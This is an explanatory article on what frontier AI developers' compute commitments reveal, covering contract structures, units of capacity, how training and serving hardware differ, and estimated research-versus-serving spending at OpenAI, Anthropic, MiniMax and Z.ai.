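# What AI Developers' Compute Commitments Reveal About Their Plans

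## What does an AI developer buy when it signs a compute contract?

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to build and run AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use more of it than almost anyone. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. They sign contracts for it, often years before delivery, with cloud providers, equipment suppliers and data centre operators. A compute commitment is any announced or signed undertaking to obtain compute, whether or not it binds the buyer.

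Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in its stock-market prospectus as amended on 10 November 2026. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware and money behind AI, counts nearly $10 billion in actual spending by Anthropic on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (*The finances of AI*). At that pace, the company would take more than 22 years to spend the full amount.

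Outsiders study commitments like these to infer a developer's plans, especially whether it is preparing future models or serving its current products. Judging those inferences requires knowing what the money buys.

### From chip to campus

The basic part is the AI chip, a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, its GPUs, while Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips for the companies that design them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into them. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as a standard for comparing chips, cost about $34,000 when it came out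 in 2022.

Chips that work on the same task have to exchange data quickly, so manufacturers pack them close together in server racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. That much heat in so small a space requires liquid cooling. A data centre is the building that houses the racks, along with cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, and a campus is a group of such buildings on one site. Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that OpenAI uses, covers 875 acres. When complete, it will need roughly as much electricity as Seattle and will have cost about $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

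In the simplest kind of contract, one cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle or CoreWeave, handles all of this, and the developer pays to use its machines over a network. Other deals involve more companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's, in which a company set up solely for that deal borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. A separate chain of contracts provides space for the racks. Site developers such as TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 supply land, permits, a large power connection and the ability to manage construction. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, rents the finished buildings from them and provides the space to Anthropic. Two larger companies back the payments. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops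 paying for the racks, and Google has made a similar commitment for Fluidstack's rent.

Electricity comes from a utility through the grid, from a power plant on the site, or both. Stargate Abilene starts on its own natural gas turbines and adds grid power later. The power connection is a large part of what a site developer sells, because land without one is of little use to anyone who needs to build quickly.

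A developer that signs a compute contract usually rents machines for a period, and sometimes a building to put them in. It seldom buys the machines. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so much of their compute involves no outside contract. But a parent's total is a poor guide to how much compute its lab has. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out. Epoch AI also tracks data centres with satellite images, but often cannot find out which developer uses a site, or how much of it.

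### Four units

Companies and researchers describe the size of a compute deal in units that measure different things. Companies announce deals in dollars, gigawatts or numbers of chips, and researchers convert these figures into their own units.

A dollar figure for compute may refer to rent or construction. OpenAI's compute bill for 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly $7 billion, was rent to cloud companies. Epoch AI's model puts the cost of building capacity at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the facility, land and utility works. Industry-wide totals are even less precise, because the investment figures for the biggest cloud companies include data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

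A data centre's capacity is the electrical power it can draw, often given in gigawatts (billions of watts). Some sources count only the power for computing equipment (IT power), while others count the whole facility, including cooling. The 99 data centres in Epoch AI's database total 15.7 gigawatts by the first method and 20.4 by the second. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because machines stand idle or need maintenance. Planned capacity is also easy to mistake for working capacity. The largest site on Epoch AI's list by planned size, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, but not until 2028.

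Power is a weak measure of computing ability, since newer chips do more work per watt. The H100-equivalent accounts for this by expressing a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. OpenAI's capacity, for example, rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a rise from 103,000 to about 1.7 million, or roughly seventeenfold. Each gigawatt therefore provided nearly twice as much computing power at the end of the period as at the start. H100-equivalents are still imprecise, because they are based on the speeds in manufacturers' data sheets and real performance varies.

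A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and researchers describe a training run by the total number of FLOP it took. xAI's Grok 4, for example, took around 500 trillion trillion. An H100 chip can perform just under 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second at its peak, so a million of them could in theory do that much arithmetic in about three days. Real workloads achieve only a fraction of peak speed, called utilisation, so the true time would be several times longer. A contract fixes how much hardware the developer can use and for how long, but not how many FLOP go into any one model.

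### Three uses

Developers use compute in three main ways. The best known is the final training run, the long computation that produces a released model. The second is all other research and development, which includes experiments at various scales, trial runs that test an idea before the company commits to it, unreleased models, and synthetic data (training material that other models generate). The third is serving, or running finished models for customers.

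Dividing compute into only training and serving, as people often do, greatly understates how much goes to R&D other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only around a tenth of that paid for the final runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on serving that year.

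Inference means running a trained model for any purpose, but many sources use the word as if it meant only serving customers. A company also does inference for research when it has a model write synthetic data, or when it trains one with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from how they score. Equipment that suits inference is therefore not necessarily meant for customers, although these workloads do differ in their chip and network requirements.

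### Research or serving, now or later

Developers rarely say how they will use the capacity they buy. When Anthropic expanded its agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it described up to 5 gigawatts of capacity "for training and deploying Claude" but didn't say how much would go to each. When commentators infer the use themselves, they tend to conflate whether the capacity is for research or serving with whether it is for current or later models. These are separate questions, and their answers can combine in four ways.

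| | Today's models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Improving a model already on sale | Developing its successor |
| **Serving** | Running current products for customers | Running products that do not exist yet |

Research on today's models is the least noticed of the four. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it kept training new versions of the model, including one that generates images and one that searches the web. Epoch AI puts the compute for such updates at anywhere from 1% to 100% of what the original model took. This was research spending on a product people were already using.

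xAI is a clear example of a developer using compute for research on a later model. It also shows how little a data centre's location can reveal, since xAI is training its next model at a site where it has also agreed to rent capacity to a competitor. In a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), the company states that it is training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of its data centres in Memphis. The same passage describes an agreement for Anthropic to rent capacity at Colossus II and its older neighbour for $1.25 billion a month.

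Serving today's models is what most people picture when they hear that AI needs data centres. OpenAI does it for around a billion users.

That leaves capacity to serve later models. Using the first public version of the prospectus, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* commitments for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the company will divide it, but whatever part goes to customers will almost certainly run models that Anthropic has yet to release. That part is a bet on future sales. It differs from research because customers will use it and pay for it, and from current products because the models are not out yet. Observers will miss this category if they ask only whether capacity is for training or products, or only whether it is for now or later. They may then conclude, without support from the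 contract, that the developer is content with what it already sells because the capacity is for products, or that it is planning a giant training run because the capacity starts in 2029.

The table's distinctions also blur over time, because a lease can outlast a generation of models. Anthropic's TPU lease runs for five years. Epoch AI found that developers stop using a leading chip for frontier training a median of 3.9 years after its release, though these chips remain widely used for other work. The same rack can help train one model early in the lease and serve that model's successors near the end.

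### Who reads the contracts

Forecasters want to know how fast AI will improve, so they care most about the share of compute that goes to research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that a leading company would eventually use 35% of its compute for research experiments and another 20% to generate training data. A compute commitment is useful for such a forecast only if the forecaster can guess how the developer will divide the compute among its uses.

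Governments have used compute to influence AI development for some years. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and several governments impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Those requirements depend on the FLOP used to train a particular model, and a contract for gigawatts gives at most an upper limit on that figure. How the chips are used hardly matters to officials who plan electricity supply, since a gigawatt is the same load on the grid regardless.

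Rivals look at each other's total capacity. An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's own 1.9.

Investors worry about how much Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted the company's long commitments with its customers' freedom to leave, and warned that margins would come under heavy pressure if demand slowed. For shareholders, research and serving differ partly in timing, since chips used to serve customers bring in revenue immediately, while those used for experiments may pay off only through a later model, or never. Anthropic's exposure also depends on how much of the headline sum it must pay whatever happens.

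## How does capacity for training differ from capacity for serving users?

Most AI chips can both train models and serve customers, but the two jobs have different bottlenecks. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, describes three limits on any computation: how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, how much data it can move per second, and how much data it can hold at once. Large-scale training depends most on arithmetic speed and the network between chips, while serving is often limited first by memory. Chips, networks and buildings designed for one job therefore differ somewhat from those designed for the other, and outsiders can observe some of the differences.

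### A training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and software corrects the weights a little at a time.

Each correction is one step. Software splits a batch of text, perhaps 16 million tokens, among groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model. Each group runs its share through its copy, compares the predictions with the real text, and works backwards to find how each weight should change. These suggested changes, called gradients, differ because each group processed different text, so the groups average them and apply the same correction to every copy. A group that started the next step early would be using outdated weights, so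 all the groups have to wait for the slowest one.

The exchange also has to keep up with the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives an H100 a link of 450 gigabytes per second to the other seven chips in its server, but only 50 gigabytes per second to chips elsewhere. Suppose that each server holds a full copy of the model. Working backwards takes about four operations per weight for every token, and averaging the gradients sends about four bytes per weight over the server's outside links. The fours cancel, so the number of tokens a server needs in each step is its arithmetic speed divided by its network speed:

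8 × 989 trillion operations per second ÷ 400 billion bytes per second ≈ 19,800 tokens

That is about 2,475 tokens per chip. With fewer, the chips finish their arithmetic and wait for the network. In this simple arrangement, a batch of 16 million tokens can keep only about 6,500 H100s busy, and developers can't enlarge the batch forever, because past a certain size the extra text hardly improves the correction. Faster chips raise the minimum if the links stay the same. Nvidia's later B200 does 2.25 times as much arithmetic, so it needs 5,625 tokens per chip, according to *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of study notes by yashjayswal24. Developers get around the limit by also splitting the model's layers across servers and by using systems that connect more chips with fast links.

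Developers have reason to put the many chips for a large training run on one site, because short cables carry far more data for the money than long ones. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that the network Google designed for its latest training chip can join more than 134,000 of them in one installation and carry up to 47 petabits (47 million billion bits) per second between its two halves.

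Waiting for the slowest group also means that one failure can hold up the whole run. If a chip broke down once every five years on average, a run on 100,000 chips would lose one about every 26 minutes. Engineers therefore save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google aims for its training chip to spend over 97% of its time on useful work, partly by routing data around broken links without stopping the job. In a 100-day run, each percentage point equals one day. But a training site can tolerate a complete outage better than a product can, because the outage delays the model without cutting off customers in the middle of a task.

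A training site doesn't have to be near users, because the training text is on site before the run starts and the run produces a file of weights weeks or months later. The site can therefore be in a remote place with cheap power. Its power demand is steady from day to night but can swing sharply within seconds, because thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results.

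### A conversation

According to imec's *What is your GPU*, serving has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and caches intermediate results for every token. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it reads the cache instead of reprocessing the earlier conversation, then adds an entry for the token it has just produced.

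Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, because the chip can apply each weight to thousands of tokens at once. When it generates an answer for a single user, it has to read every weight from memory for each token. A model with 30 billion 16-bit (two-byte) weights occupies 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Reading those 60 gigabytes at 3.35 trillion bytes per second takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most 56 tokens per second.

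Serving many users together fixes most of this waste. Once the chip has read a weight, it can use it for every conversation in progress. With B conversations it performs 2 × B operations for every two bytes it reads, which is B operations per byte. Baseten's *2.4 Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* gives the number at which the H100 is in balance:

989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte

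So an H100 needs roughly 300 simultaneous requests before arithmetic becomes the limit. Below that number, a chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would produce hardly any more text. Using the 16-bit speed on Nvidia's H100 data sheet, 1,979 trillion operations per second, would overstate the threshold. That speed applies only when half of a model's weights are zero, in a fixed pattern, and ordinary models get half of it.

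Many current models need even more users. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, so the chip uses each weight for only a fraction of the conversations. If every token used one-eighth of the weights, the threshold would be about 2,400. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) argues that developers can keep making models sparser in this way until they run out of simultaneous users. But it estimates that one rack needs only about a thousandth of the traffic of Google's Gemini to run economically, which any serious provider can reach.

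Each conversation's cache also takes up memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes of cache, even though this model compresses it. At that size, 300 conversations would need 84 gigabytes, which is more than an H100's memory even before the model's weights are loaded. This is one reason providers spread large models over many chips.

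Epoch AI's calculation also includes the work of reading prompts. For B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the rack needs approximately:

- 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic
- 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for moving data

The chips spend the 869 milliseconds reading the weights a thousand times, once for each token of an answer, and each reading serves all the users. Software can process one group's prompts while it generates another group's answers, so the longer of the two tasks determines the total time. The two take equally long at about 870 users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, this crossover falls to 130 users, because arithmetic grows faster than data movement as conversations lengthen. Real systems fall short of these ideal speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak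 memory speed, so the true crossovers are higher.

A given stock of chips can generate far fewer tokens when conversations are long. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. AI agents, programs that use tools to work through long tasks, produce long conversations. SemiAnalysis finds that these conversations overfill the chips' memory, so providers must move part of the cache to ordinary memory or disks. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, a server that kept its cache only in chip memory did 60% of its prompt-reading work on text it had already processed. Adding shared storage raised its output 3.7-fold, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the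 Fix* (2026). WEKA has an obvious interest in that result, but the test illustrates why serving equipment includes much besides AI chips.

A provider must also choose between total output and speed for each user. Nexithon Technologies cites tests by MLCommons, an industry body, of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated nearly 49,000 tokens per second, but each user received only 32 per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second and nearly all waited less than 0.2 seconds, but total output fell to about 800 tokens per second. Capacity for serving users therefore depends on how long their conversations are and how much delay they will accept.

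### Sites, reliability and the working day

Like training, serving needs fast links between chips, but among fewer of them. One copy of a model may occupy a single rack, and it doesn't need to exchange data with the copy in the next rack. A provider can therefore serve a million users from one campus or from twenty smaller sites, as long as each site holds at least one copy and gets enough traffic to keep it busy.

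Placing servers near users usually saves little time. Light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a user 3,000 kilometres away waits an extra 30 milliseconds, round trip, for a reply to begin. In the MLCommons tests, even the lightly loaded system could take nearly 200 milliseconds to begin a reply. Spoken conversation is an exception. SemiAnalysis, in *InferenceX Articles*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time, so users notice any delay at once. Legal requirements to keep data in a particular country can also limit where the servers are placed.

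A broken server disrupts serving less than training, because the provider can send its requests to other servers. But customers notice immediately when a whole serving site fails, so a serving site needs backup power more than a training site does, and its owner needs spare capacity at another site.

Unlike a pre-training run's need for chips, user demand also rises and falls with the working day, so a provider that wants to answer promptly at the busiest hour has to own or rent enough chips for that hour.

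### Chips designed for one job

In April 2026, Google announced separate chips for training and serving, the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i. Vahdat explains that the company had foreseen growing demand for inference several years earlier, which it had to do because chips take much longer to develop than software. Gupta and Mugazambi give the specifications of both chips. The last row below shows the H100 calculation applied to both chips, with 4-bit weights.

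| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit (trillion operations per second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed (trillion bytes per second) | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Memory on the processor itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in one tightly linked group | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| Simultaneous requests before arithmetic is the limit | about 480 | about 290 |

The 8t can do more arithmetic, and the 8i has more and faster memory, but their networks differ more than their processors do. Each 8t connects to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, which suits the regular pattern in which chips exchange data during training. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token may need to reach any chip in the group, and crossing a grid of 1,024 chips can take 16 hops. Google rearranged the links on the 8i so that no route takes more than seven hops.

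Even so, the 8i has four-fifths of the 8t's peak speed, and its balance between arithmetic and memory is almost exactly that of the H100, which developers have used for both training and serving for years. Vahdat says that both chips "can run various workloads" but are more efficient on those they were designed for. An order for 8i chips is therefore less informative than the label suggests, particularly since Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i as optimised for "inference and reinforcement learning", and reinforcement learning is mostly R&D. Google has since added the 8tx, which it recommends for confidential inference and small-scale training despite the "t" in the name. The name of Amazon's Trainium is also a poor guide to its use, since Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of these chips.

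Some chips are much more specialised, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which is designed for the prompt-reading stage of inference. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) takes the chip as an early sign that inference for AI agents will need more specialised hardware than training-era GPUs.

Other chips are designed for speed for the individual user, where ordinary GPUs do badly. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight B200s has fast enough memory to generate about 3,000 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, an open model. In practice GPUs are far slower, because they lose time starting and coordinating many small pieces of work. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that generation speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory speed, so doubling generation speed requires memory that is eight times faster. Cerebras and Groq built chips that keep the model's weights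 on the processor. Cerebras now serves some of OpenAI's customers, and Nvidia took over Groq's chip team in a $20 billion deal, as Peake recounts. Such chips are the clearest hardware evidence of capacity meant for serving users, because the people most willing to pay for very fast answers are customers waiting for them.

### Where the two jobs overlap

Much of what developers call training now consists of generating text, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write many attempts at each task. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every attempt. But generation uses the chips less efficiently. If generation ran at 10% of peak speed and the training steps at 40%, generation would take 57% of the chip time. Developers also discard some attempts, for example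 when the model succeeds every time and comparing the attempts teaches it nothing. Discarding half would raise generation's share of chip time to 73%.

The chips that write these attempts need the same memory and short links as chips that serve customers. They can also be in another building, because they send back only text and scores and occasionally receive new weights. Making synthetic data is even more flexible. Nobody is waiting for it, so the developer can do it at any site or hour and fill every chip with as many requests as memory allows.

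Research also does not always need a giant campus, because many experiments use a small fraction of the chips in a final training run. A developer could fill a fairly ordinary data centre with experiments, none of which needed 100,000 chips to work together.

Even the biggest kind of training run can be spread across sites. Suppose two campuses each hold a copy of a model with a trillion weights. After each step they have to swap about two terabytes of gradients. A link of 10 terabits per second does this in 1.6 seconds, and if a step lasts ten seconds, software can overlap the transfer with computation. A link of one terabit per second would need 16 seconds, leaving the chips idle much of the time. Distance is almost irrelevant, since 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds five milliseconds, but the developer needs a great deal of fibre to carry the data fast enough. Gupta and Mugazambi say that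 Google's software can now train on more than a million TPUs at once, far more than the 134,000 that fit on one network. An unsigned summary of the announcement, corsummit.netlify.app, describes the larger figure as spanning several sites.

Serving, especially of smaller models, is a natural second use for aging chips that developers have retired from frontier training. Another company can also take over the chips, as when xAI leased Colossus 1, its first large training site, to Anthropic.

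User demand rises and falls each day, which gives developers a reason to switch some chips between serving users and other work. If demand at the afternoon peak is twice the overnight low, half the serving chips are free in the small hours. Reinforcement learning attempts, synthetic data generation and small experiments can use those chips because they can stop in the morning and resume the next night, unlike a pre-training run across tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a data centre is serving customers just because it draws steady power around the clock.

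Much compute is now fungible, meaning that a developer can easily move it between jobs, but moving it from training to serving is easier than the reverse. A campus built for pre-training already has the memory and short links that serving requires, though its expensive site-wide network goes mostly unused when it serves customers. A set of small serving sites can take on much of a developer's research, but it can't host a large pre-training run unless someone connects the sites with very high-capacity links. Evidence that a site can do large-scale training is therefore weak evidence that it will, but a site without the network is unlikely to host the next big pre-training run.

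### Serving capacity is growing faster than compute

Training and serving users have different limits, so the same purchase of chips can add more to one kind of capacity than to the other. Epoch AI began to measure this in November 2026 with its Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as the usual measure, arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how much work each type of chip can do on a fixed set of tasks typical of AI agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines these scores with chip sales data. Total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. For each unit of arithmetic, the world's stock of chips could do nearly 80% more agent work than a year before.

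The individual scores reported by Nexithon Technologies help explain the gap. Nvidia's GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, but about 25 times the capacity for running agents on the index. Part of the gain comes from linking 72 chips instead of eight, which alone yields about 1.9 times the capacity per chip with processors of the same generation. Nvidia also credits its 72-chip links when it claims up to 20 times as many simultaneous agents per megawatt as with its older H200. Fast links inside a rack are therefore not evidence that a buyer plans to train models.

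The index models one kind of work, and a different mix of conversations would give different multiples. As recently as May, Epoch AI expected serving capacity to grow at the same rate as arithmetic capacity. The chips behind the increase are also among the best for training, and reinforcement learning benefits from faster generation as much as customers do, so the November finding doesn't mean that developers have turned from research to products.

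How much capacity a contract provides depends on whether the chips will be used for training or for serving users. An order for 100,000 GB300s equals 250,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 2.5 million for running agents. A figure near the first is better for estimating how large a model the buyer could train, and one closer to the second for estimating how many customers it could serve.

### What an outsider can observe

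The table rates features that an outsider might learn about from announcements, permits, satellite images or suppliers. A strong indicator makes one use, training or serving users, much more likely than the other. A weak one shifts the odds a little, and an empty one is about equally likely with either use.

| Feature | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips built for very fast answers, such as those of Cerebras | Strong, for serving | Waiting customers are the main buyers of extra speed, although long reinforcement learning tasks can benefit too |
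| A high-capacity network joining tens of thousands of chips | Strong, for large-scale training | Serving gains little from it, but the site can switch to serving later |
| Dedicated links of many terabits per second between AI sites | Strong, for training across sites | Customers' requests and answers need far less |
| Power use that follows the working day | Strong, for serving | Pre-training runs day and night |
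| Steady power use day and night | Weak, for training | Research can fill serving chips overnight |
| Chips sold for inference, such as the TPU 8i | Weak, for serving | They also suit reinforcement learning and synthetic data |
| Many small sites close to cities | Weak, for serving | They make large pre-training runs unlikely, but can do other research |
| Extensive backup power | Weak, for serving | Customers notice outages, but some operators install it everywhere |
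| One very large campus | Weak, for training | The largest runs favour it, but it can serve customers equally well |
| Older chips | Weak, for serving | Newer chips displace them from frontier training, but they still suit experiments |
| A remote site with cheap power | Empty | Low costs attract both uses, and distance adds little delay |
| Racks of 72 closely linked GPUs | Empty | Both uses benefit from the links |
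| The word "inference" in an announcement | Empty | It covers research as well as serving |

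## How do developers divide their compute between research and customers?

Hardware alone seldom shows whether a developer uses its chips for research or for customers, so spending figures are better evidence. Leaked investor documents, press reports and stock-market filings give a rough split for four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At all four, research and development took about half of that spending or more.

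| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving | R&D share | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Investor documents, partly projections |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Press reports |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Prospectus |
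| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports, with serving inferred from the profit margin |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3.0 billion | more than half | Prospectus |

These companies keep their accounts in different ways, so some of the differences between rows come from bookkeeping.

### OpenAI

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024. It then combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

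The two-year assumption hardly affects the split. R&D would be 69% of the total if OpenAI had not spread the cost at all, and 77% if it had spread the cost over three years. A bigger weakness is that the documents contain projections for the last quarter of the year. But the serving figure is at least plausible, since $1.8 billion is about half of OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion.

Final training runs needed a separate estimate. For the most expensive one, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly rent ($1.50 to $3 per chip). Values in the middle of those ranges give:

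63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to chip-hours. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of spending on R&D compute. With all three inputs at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of that spending. Most of the money would therefore have gone elsewhere even if the estimates were quite far off.

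The other 90% still includes some large training runs, because Epoch AI counted only models that OpenAI released or announced by the end of March 2025. Any work on GPT-5, which came out later, falls into that 90%.

In 2025, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts R&D at about half of that. Spending on serving customers more than quadrupled from the year before, while R&D spending rose by around 60%.

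OpenAI's research capacity roughly tripled even as research's share of its spending fell from three-quarters to half. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D by the end of 2025. A year earlier, it had about 386,000 for all purposes. If research used 74% of those, in line with its share of spending, it had about 285,000.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. They also publish most of their models, which allowed Denain and Wu to estimate the cost of the final training runs and see whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over four quarters, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. OpenAI's share, calculated the same way, was 9.6%.

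The method turns an estimate of a model's training FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of one trillion trillion FLOP on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $2.2 million. Denain and Wu use ranges of 15 to 35% for pre-training utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price. Those two ranges alone can change the cost of the same run almost fivefold.

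MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The total is also a little doubtful, because another Epoch AI table based on the same prospectus lists $142 million for only three quarters, and the two figures can't both be right unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in the fourth. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers and omits research on its own machines, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

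The finding that final training runs take a minority of R&D compute is much firmer than any comparison between companies. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others, and so spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and the estimates are too uncertain to read much into the difference.

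A simpler explanation for the very high R&D shares of both companies in the table is that they had few customers to serve. Z.ai had revenue of only $27 million in the first half of 2025, so its 95% share reflects low sales at least as much as a preference for developing future models.

### Anthropic

For 2025, Epoch AI relied on reports in The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training and earned a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. Epoch AI treated the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers. The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches the cloud bill The Information reported for Anthropic that year. The match gives the estimate some support, although all the numbers come from the same outlet, and direct costs can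 include things other than compute.

The main category in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, "compute and infrastructure", came to $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This category includes both research and serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the prospectus also splits the first-half bill. Most of it went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. If there were no other uses, R&D would have taken more than two-thirds.

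Anthropic's serving cost is surprisingly low, at less than a third of its compute bill. That is under $3 billion, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with the 60 cents implied by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. More efficient chips and models or higher prices could explain some of the fall, but Anthropic may also define serving more narrowly than Epoch AI did, so the two numbers are poor evidence of how much cheaper Claude has become to run.

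Anthropic added the third quarter when it amended the prospectus on 2 November. Sacra, a research firm, gives compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion for the quarter, and the ratio of revenue to compute for the quarter before. Together with the half-year totals, these give the whole series:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
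| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

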